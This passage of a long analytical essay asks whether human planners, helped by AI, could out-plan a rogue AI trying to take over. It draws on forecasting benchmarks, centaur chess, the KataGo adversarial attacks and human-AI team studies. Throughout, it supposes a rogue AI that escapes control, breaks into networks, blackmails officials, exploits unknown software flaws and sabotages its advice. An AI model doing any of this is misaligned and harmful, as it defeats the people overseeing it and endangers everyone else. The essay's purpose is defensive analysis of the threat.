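The human forecasts in the comparison all come from a single round in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasters who answered different questions at different times, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In late November, Scott Alexander still cited the July post as evidence that AI had caught up.

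Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but several of its objections are sound. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update as news arrives. Some market questions also need little judgement. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster could approach with a table of past temperatures.

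Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies market prices can score well without any foresight.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better.

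At the top of the table, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, both clearly above the score for copying the market price. They came closest to beating the market convincingly. The superforecasters could also see the price, and one noted that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying therefore explains most of ordinary models' performance on these questions, but it does not explain why the best system matched the best people. The one-point gap between them means little, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

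Evidence from a different set of questions also suggests that AI forecasts can add information to a market price. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, which would not have happened if the system had only copied the market. However, much of this work used questions that had already resolved, so a model may have come across the answers in its training data or in a search. *AIA Forecaster* describes a procedure for detecting such leaks, but the forecasting platform Metaculus, in its research review *AI forecasting in 2026*, still prefers contests about events that have not yet happened.

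Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its own forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Both scores assume that the Democrat wins in Alaska. The result is weaker evidence than 16 independent questions would provide, because the superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in several states, and one national swing could have proved them right in all of those states. The comparison also didn't include an AI.

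### The Metaculus tournaments

Professional forecasters had always beaten AI "bots" in the tournaments Metaculus runs between them, and Good Judgment took some comfort from this. In September, Wilson (2026) reported a much closer result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Between January and April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots it chose. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

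| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The interval for spring 2026 includes both zero and a lead of almost five points for the professionals, so the result doesn't prove a tie. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, so some of the bots' strength came from combining their forecasts.

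The next tournament was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Only four of the ten professionals now beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08, so adding more AI systems does not help if most of them forecast poorly.

The professionals' scores may partly reflect help from AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and support their analysis, so these contests do not show how people would perform without it.

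### Is there a ceiling?

A year before, AI had been clearly behind the best human forecasters on Metaculus. Parity removes an advantage the defenders might have hoped to keep, but it does not show that AI can far exceed human level. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats the next two years as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If AI levels off near the best people, the remaining error is probably unavoidable, but if it keeps improving at the same rate, people were never close to the limit.

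The summer result fits either outcome, because the bot team improved by about one point after spring, which is well within the range of chance. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, sees reasons to expect more progress. For example, some bots still cannot read web pages that people can, which should be easy to fix.

The limits of foresight also depend on what the forecaster knows. Someone who follows the news may give a cabinet vote a 50% chance of passing, while someone who has read the ministers' messages may be nearly certain of the result. A rogue AI that had broken into its opponents' networks could therefore predict their actions better than any forecasting tournament score would suggest, even if it were no better at forecasting.

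Neither contest provides much evidence about plans that take years, because the Metaculus questions resolved within months and ForecastBench has existed only since 2024. Still, if Barak and Edelman are right, a difference in skill should show most clearly at these shorter horizons, before uncertainty overwhelms it. An AI that only equals the best people over three months would then be unlikely to outclass them over ten years.

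Planning also requires forecasts of what will happen if the planner takes a particular action. A general, for example, needs to know whether a port will fall if the fleet moves north. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls these conditional forecasts and describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters at this but expected it to improve gradually.

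Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Cities that evacuate before a storm may suffer more damage than those that do not, because officials order evacuations when they expect the worst storms. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Unlike with a real country, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

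Defenders would have particular trouble forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within that time. Officials who trusted such forecasts could prepare for a much weaker AI than the one they faced.

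### Advantages that a forecasting score does not measure

A planner who can't predict far ahead can still gain by reacting faster. In the earlier example, errors doubled every two days, so a planner who checks the situation and changes course every 20 days faces errors that have grown about a thousandfold, while one who does so every two days faces only a doubling. Here, frequent correction reduces errors as much as a huge improvement in the initial measurements would. However good its forecasts are, a committee that meets once a week can't correct its plans as often as a machine that can do so all day.

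Preparing for more cases helps too. Suppose a crisis could develop in a thousand equally likely ways. A staff with time to write 20 plans will have the right one ready 2% of the time. An AI that writes 800 will have it 80% of the time, even though it is no better at predicting the crisis. Current systems already work at about this speed. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast about the common cold that drew on 212 sources and took five minutes. Defenders can buy the same speed and use it before an attack begins.

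A planner can also shape events instead of predicting them. A forecaster who gives a close vote a 50% chance may be perfectly accurate, but someone who can persuade or blackmail a committee member needs a forecast less. Forecasting tournaments don't measure this ability, because the people and bots in them are supposed to predict the outcome without influencing it.

These abilities matter because a takeover would have many steps. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds only about 11% of the time. Better forecasting might help a rogue AI choose safer steps, but recovering from failures would help it more. With one independent second try at each step, the chance of success rises to about 66%. Defenders who cannot predict the plan can still prevent the second tries if they notice the first failure and act quickly.

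## What does human-computer chess show?

AI has only recently matched the best human forecasters. In chess, machines overtook people in the 1990s, so the game has a longer record of what a person can add to a stronger machine. Chess players call a chess program an engine, and a team of a human and an engine a centaur. For about a decade, centaurs won tournaments against the best engines, but their advantage then disappeared.

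### Advanced chess

In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat every one. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes an experiment he tried in León, Spain, in 1998. He played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov, and each player had a computer with the chess engine of his choice and a database of a few million games.

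A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov says this was because the engines caught both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to confirm that, and the players had little time to consult their machines. If he is right, though, giving both sides the same tool helps the weaker side more. Both sides in León were centaurs, so the match didn't test whether a centaur could beat an engine playing alone.

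### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifying round, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. In the main event, each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

The entrants included two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Neither reached the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. In the same month, Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams, who had no computer, by 5½ to ½, as listed in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Tournaments and Matches*.

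The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their Elo ratings as 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would on average score 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)) of the points, or about one point in every 300 games. In the final, the amateurs beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2½ to 1½. Many onlookers suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them.

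Kasparov concluded from the result that, in general, a weak human with a machine and a better process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) still recommended this rule to businesses sixteen years later. If the rule held for human-AI planning teams, it would be very good news, because a government can improve its procedures more easily than it can find geniuses or build the world's best AI.

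The evidence for the rule is weaker than its fame suggests. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so a single win decided the match. "Weak human" is also a misleading description of the winners, because it refers to their skill at chess without a computer, which the tournament didn't test. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they knew in detail how each of their engines judged different kinds of position. Stephen had tried the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of practice games on the Playchess server.

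### How the advantage faded

Playchess hosted eight of these tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes, according to Ozymandias (2019), a regular competitor. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) say in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently finished first. The distinction between centaur and machine was not always clear, because one early champion, Zorchamp, relied on the chess machine Hydra.

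Engines playing alone were already close behind human-computer teams. In the main stage of the June 2006 event, six points out of eight were enough to qualify directly for the final. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who took part, reported that three copies of the engine Rybka scored 5½ without human help. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that a 32-processor computer called Mission Control came first in the qualifying stage in 2007. It came only sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer, and Iweta Rajlich, an expert on one of the main openings, won.

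By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Kenneth Regan thought the human advantage was nearly gone, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...*. Regan compared the quality of moves in freestyle games with that in games between engines. A fair comparison is hard because another engine has to judge the moves. Regan first used a later version of Rybka as the judge, which might have biased the results because many freestyle teams had used early versions of it. He therefore repeated the comparison with Stockfish in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

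The Freestyle Battle of 2014 appears to be the last large tournament that a human-led team won ahead of engines playing alone. Thirty players each played all the others over two months, and Anson Williams of England and a team of helpers finished a point ahead of the field (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). They won partly by avoiding blunders. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, argued that blunders strongly influenced the results, although they affected only about 5% of the play, and that the top places went to those who reliably beat the weakest entrants.

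A 2017 tournament shows how little difference humans made by then. After 20 rounds, an engine called Zor had 11½ points and the best centaurs had 11, according to an unofficial table by Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. About nine in ten games were draws. The table rated Zor 11 points above the best centaur, which implies an expected score of 51.6% for Zor in games between them. Zor had also faced some unusually weak opponents, and some of the site's labels for who was playing as a centaur were wrong. The table is therefore poor evidence that engines had become better than centaurs, but it gives no sign that people were still adding anything.

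### What the human did, and why it stopped helping

Centaur players had three main jobs. They chose the opening, decided between engines that disagreed, and told the engines which lines of play to examine. People on a planning team would similarly choose which crises to prepare for, decide between AI advisers, and tell them what to look at more closely.

Choosing the opening worked because engines were predictable. Before the final, Cramton and Stephen looked up Dobrov's habits in a database and prepared several lines. In the game they won, they followed their preparation for so long that they gained two minutes on the clock while Dobrov used six. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who came second in 2014, prepared the same way for a game against an engine playing automatically and won.

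This advantage shrank as everyone acquired the same information, which made opponents hard to surprise. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) lists the tools now available, including shared records of other users' computer analysis and a Chinese database that rates every opening move.

Choosing between engines was useful while they had different faults. Cramton and Stephen usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed each separately, then compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. At one point in the decisive game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but Cramton and Stephen moved their queen because this forced Dobrov to misplace his. A few moves later, Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but he lost the game.

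A program can learn this job too. Shoresh and Loewenstein built artificial centaurs from Maia, a program trained to imitate fairly strong human players, and Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

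| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a program trained only on game results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by a program that could simulate both players and the opponent | 0.80 |

At its strongest setting, the engine in the third row would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself. It was a mediocre manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would also play the rest of the game. The trained manager wasn't given the suggested moves, and learned from results which partner to rely on in each kind of position. This supports Kasparov's view that managing a team is a different skill from playing well, but it also removes the reason to have a person do the managing.

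The gain also depended on the partners being of similar strength. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both managers still improved on Leela's own results when Leela was moderately stronger, but neither did with the strongest versions. The simulating manager continued to find positions where Maia's move was better, so the weaker partner could still help. But that manager needed an exact copy of the opponent, which no real player has.

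Directing the search was useful because of the horizon effect. An engine that searches a fixed number of moves ahead does not detect what happens beyond that point. A person who suspected that a line was promising could play it out on the board and restart the engine from there. Edwards used this method in 2017 against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, playing a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece and whose strength became clear only several moves later. A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move. Edwards says that engines based on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples, have since changed everything.

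As engines improved, people were left to check the engines' moves. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* described the human's role as moving from strategy to "quality control". But checking becomes harmful when the engine is good enough. Suppose a player can tell a good engine move from a bad one 95% of the time, and that overruling the engine always repairs a bad move and spoils a good one. If 100 of the engine's 1,000 moves are bad, the player repairs 95 and spoils 45. If only 10 are bad, the same player repairs nine or ten and spoils about 50, making the team worse than the engine alone.

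Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe the same imbalance in a review of chess research, but add that the useful human work may shift to other tasks rather than disappear. They cite tournament evidence that once players used strong engines, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, while skill at selecting and tuning engines mattered more. That was true of the freestyle champions, but it is less clear how much tuning a modern engine needs.

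### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people their best chance to improve on an engine's play, because players may use engines and can spend days on a move. Decades ago, Hans Berliner finished the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. A member of the US Chess forum pointed out in the thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* that, apart from the player who came last, nobody in that final won or lost more than two games.

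The 34th final has been even closer. By late August 2026, the players had finished 54% of the games and drawn all of them (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Decisive games might take longer to finish, so the remaining 46% could still include some wins. Despite the draws, entries for the preliminary round rose by almost 23% in a year.

One of Edwards's own draws shows what a person can still contribute. He planned to make his opponent, Sergey Osipov, push a pawn to a square where it would be weak. It took 37 moves to get the pawn halfway. Getting it the rest of the way would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. So Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. He thinks that slow manoeuvring of this kind may be the main hope left for human players. People might hope to do such long-range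 planning better than machines, but it was not enough to win this game.

The draw rate does not prove that people add nothing. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a centaur could be somewhat better than its engine without winning any more games. Contests between engines have the same problem. The Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions so that some produce a winner, according to The Spectator Australia.

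These draws are more encouraging for defenders than the decline of the centaur. Defenders only have to keep a rogue AI from taking over, which is more like needing a draw than a win. In correspondence chess, someone with a good engine and plenty of time can nearly always draw, even against the best players in the world. But the finalists have similar engines and start from a balanced position. Defenders with older AI, or with a rogue AI already inside their networks, would start from something more like the engine championship's bad openings.

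### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

In Go, another board game, people found a way to beat a machine far stronger than they were. Go players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They let it play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and see how the copy would respond to any position. Training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

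The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. It won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring.

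The attacking program beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs could beat the attacking program. No single scale of skill can describe these results. More capability generally makes an AI harder to stop, as the idea of a bar for takeover assumes, but a very capable system can still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent can exploit.

A person could use this attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

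KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training data. The original attack then almost stopped working, but after further training the attacking program won 47% of its games against the repaired version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested more thorough repairs, including one in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. Each repair worked against known attacks, but the researchers then trained new attacks that beat it.

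| Repair | Positions KataGo examined per move | New attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on examples of the attack, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more examples, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% attack used a new trick, while the others were variations on the ring. Ring attacks also beat a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built with a different kind of neural network. None of the repairs made KataGo safe from attack, though they made it harder to exploit when it had time to search.

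The Go result is the best example in games of narrow AI helping people against a stronger machine. The attacking program did one bounded job, and anyone could check its success from the score. But the researchers had a fixed copy of KataGo and could play as many practice games against it as their computing power allowed. If a rogue AI began as a company's own model, the company might have a copy, but the rogue AI could have changed since it escaped. A rogue AI could also look for weaknesses in the defenders' AI, which might be easier because the defenders would probably be using models that anyone can buy or download.

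### How closely does chess resemble a takeover?

A chess engine greatly strengthens someone who would otherwise play without one. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 2–4 to a commercial engine in 2006, and amateurs using engines had already finished ahead of supercomputers by then. But the person's contribution to a human-engine team shrank until it no longer showed in the results. This suggests that giving defenders good AI would make a takeover much harder, but that the people working with it would add to the difficulty only while they could still recognise its mistakes.

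In chess, human judgement continued to add strength to engines for quite a long time after they could beat the best players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and a centaur (a human playing with an engine) won a major tournament 17 years later. If AI improves at planning faster than engines improved at chess, this period will be shorter for planning.

A takeover would differ from chess in some ways that help people and others that help the AI. The biggest difference in people's favour is that they would begin with nearly all the world's power stations, factories and soldiers, whereas chess players begin with equal forces. However, engines can beat strong players even after giving up pieces. People can also do things that the rules of chess forbid, such as cutting off the opponent's electricity. A rogue AI could break the expected rules too, perhaps by using a software flaw that nobody else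 knew about, and a more capable AI would find more ways to do so.

Chess players also take turns, so an engine cannot use its speed to move several times in a row, as a rogue AI could against a slow committee. Hidden information would probably help the AI too, because people might not know that a takeover had begun, whereas a chess player knows that the game has started. In 2010, Kasparov noted that programs were improving at poker, even though bluffing and hidden cards might seem to protect human players. A program has since beaten professionals, as Wang and colleagues mention.

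Real-world plans cannot be scored instantly, and this is the difference from chess most likely to keep people useful. An engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, whereas no AI can practise taking over the world and see whether it worked. An AI's strategic judgement should therefore improve more slowly than an engine's did, and human judgement should stay valuable for longer. Defenders have the same handicap, because officials cannot test a plan for defending a country hundreds of times before using it, as Stephen could with an opening.

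Even in chess, researchers know less about planning than the results might suggest. Of the 84 recent groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed, 63 looked at how players choose a move and only 17 at longer-range planning. A program can pick excellent moves without having a plan. Most planning teams would use language models, but none of the studies of language models measured whether a person and a model together played better than either alone.

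Chess also leaves out the problem of trust, because centaur players never had to wonder whether their engine was secretly working for the opponent. People kept on a planning team to guard against sabotage by the AI would have to notice when its advice was bad, and chess players lost that skill as their engines improved.

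## Do people add anything to a strong AI outside games?

Chess players stopped improving on their engines' play once they could no longer recognise the engines' mistakes. In other work, people can still catch some of an AI's mistakes. This makes a team better than its AI alone only if the person and the AI make different mistakes and someone can tell whose answer to trust when they disagree.

### When overruling the AI helps

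Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a plan will work and gets 90% right, while an official working alone gets 75% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the official is right on 75 of the 100 questions the AI gets wrong, and wrong on 225 of the 900 it gets right. They disagree on these 300 questions, and the AI is right on three-quarters of them. An official who overrules the AI at every disagreement corrects 75 wrong answers but replaces 225 right ones, so the team gets 75% right, the same as the official alone.

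Overruling the AI helps only if the official is right more than half the time when they do it. If the official overrules it 40 times, only where the evidence is strong, and is right 30 times, the team's score rises to 92%. If the official overrules it 100 times and is right 40 times, the score falls to 88%.

The possible gain also depends on how many mistakes the AI and the official share. Throughout the table, the AI is right 90% of the time and the official 75%, but the number of cases that the AI gets wrong and the official gets right varies.

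| AI's 100 misses that the official gets right | AI's 900 successes that the official gets wrong | Team's score if someone always picks the right side | Disagreements someone must judge correctly to match the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 | 90% | 100% |
| 30 | 180 | 93% | 86% |
| 75 (unrelated mistakes) | 225 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 250 | 100% | 71% |

As in chess, the task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI answers 99% of the questions correctly and the official's mistakes are still unrelated to the AI's, they disagree on about 255 questions, and the AI is right on 97% of those.

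Planning can give people more opportunity to add something to a strong AI than a yes-or-no question does. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are several options, a team may choose one that neither member first proposed.

### The average result

The usual starting point is a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is an effect size, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On this scale, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

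Teams fell short by 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out ahead by 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to rule out that the true gain there is zero. A planning team does both kinds of task, since drafting a plan is creative work and approving one is a decision. If the pattern holds for planning, people should help more with drafting plans than with approving them.

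Whether the person or the AI was better made a larger difference. Teams gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so people often had to judge an AI that was better than they were.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The 2026 successor by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of studies. It found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better partner. The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments, so it is unclear whether the problem has grown since 2024. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small sample of this work. The review included only peer-reviewed experiments, so probably few of them used the latest models.

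Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That would suit defenders who could, for example, have an AI search a power grid for weak points while engineers decide which repairs are practical. But the researchers did not vary the division of labour themselves, and the experiments that divided the task may have differed from the others in other ways.

People may also need more practice than most experiments allow. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 told participants the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants weren't told the right answer, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. With both explanations and right answers, teams did better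 by 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments compared the two conditions directly. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether the finding applies to language models.

Defenders could get this kind of practice from drills with known answers, such as finding flaws a colleague has planted in a network. They could not get it for a plan that takes years, because people learn little from late or unclear feedback.

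### Doctors and AI

Medicine has some of the best trials, because researchers can compare a diagnosis with a known answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with language models, and doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of them. In the earliest, which involved 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained little of what it could offer. One possible reason is that people discount AI advice when it is right, a finding cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

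The most recent of the three, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a closer collaboration. Each of 70 clinicians either saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first, and the AI then combined the two opinions. It reports 85% accuracy when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with the usual resources. The gain over unaided doctors was much larger than in the earliest trial, but there was still no clear gain over the AI alone.

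The order also affected how independent the AI's opinion was. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a check of 58 cases from the trial. The AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently, and in 3% when it went first. An AI may therefore repeat an official's suspicions if the official shares them before asking for its view.

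*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and language models, each collected separately. It used over 40,000 diagnoses by doctors on 2,133 written cases, along with five language models' diagnoses of the same cases. A formula combined the answers, giving more weight to sources that had done well on other cases. Groups that included both doctors and models beat individual doctors, individual models, and groups made up only of doctors or only of models.

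This worked because the doctors and models made different mistakes. Most of the models were better than the average doctor, but when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor had it 30% to 38% of the time. The formula determined whose answer to trust, but it needed many past cases with known answers, and defenders have no such record of attempted takeovers. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old now, and a stronger model would leave fewer missed diagnoses for doctors to catch.

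### Joint forecasts

Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that AI benchmarks leave out an earlier part of its forecasters' work, deciding which questions to ask. The company's Warren Hatch expects people to keep a role where data are sparse and conditions are changing. This is plausible, but the company doesn't report a test comparing superforecasters with AI to the same AI alone.

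In an experiment cited in *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), language-model assistants improved human forecasters' accuracy by 23%. That figure does not show whether people with the assistants were more accurate than the AI alone. If the professionals in the Metaculus tournaments used AI, their near-tie with the bots suggests that a person with AI is not much more accurate than AI alone.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which people and 20 language models predicted how well new ventures would do. The researchers combined the best human's ranking with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the real outcomes, lower than Gemini's alone, because the human's ranking was less accurate. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known in advance which model would do best. The study also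 tested only the averaging of finished forecasts, and people who discussed the ventures with an AI might have done better.

Alur and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining AI forecasts with market prices. The combination beat both the AI alone and the market alone, which is complementarity. However, the human side was a whole market of traders, some of whom may have used AI too.

Whether a combination helps depends on the forecasters' errors. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats what they already know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that this matters even more when people do not know how good the AI is. If they know its quality exactly, any new information in its forecasts is useful.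 If they don't, they can be sure of improving on their own forecasts only when

*γ* < *δν*

Here *γ* is the most that the person's and the AI's errors might move together, *δ* is the least that the AI's forecasts might move with the truth, and *ν* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If *δ* is 0.5 and *ν* is 60%, *γ* must be below 0.3. For an expert whose *ν* is 20%, *γ* must be below 0.1. Better forecasters therefore need a lower *γ* to benefit safely from an AI they have not tested.

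Byun and Wilder compared 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench with forecasts by GPT-5 models and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. Using the AI safely added nothing to the human forecasts. Telling the AI to take a contrarian view lowered the correlation to about 0.5 but hardly improved the combined forecast. People and AI are probably less alike than the 0.96 suggests, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance have the same error, however differently they reasoned. The average squared errors were also strangely large, at 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the AI, since always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives 0.25.

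### Running a warehouse

Coding trials usually compare programmers with and without AI but don't test the AI alone. A business task comes closer than coding to what a planning team does. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants in a classroom play a game, ordering stock over many periods without knowing future demand or whether every shipment would arrive. A standard formula suggested each order, and in some versions of the game a language model could revise the suggestion.

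| Who made the decisions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula, no person | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person giving strategic guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the model, with the final say on every order | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision did better than both the model and the people who had only the formula. They helped most when the model was wrong about the situation, for example when it failed to detect that an order had been lost. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the version of the game, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

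The strategic guidance, however, did not help. In this game, people were useful only when they could check each order, although people often assume that they should set the strategy and leave the details to the machine. Checking every decision is practical for a warehouse but much less so in a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds. The game used only three sets of demand data, so the result may not hold even for other warehouses.

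### Roles that do not depend on being more skilled

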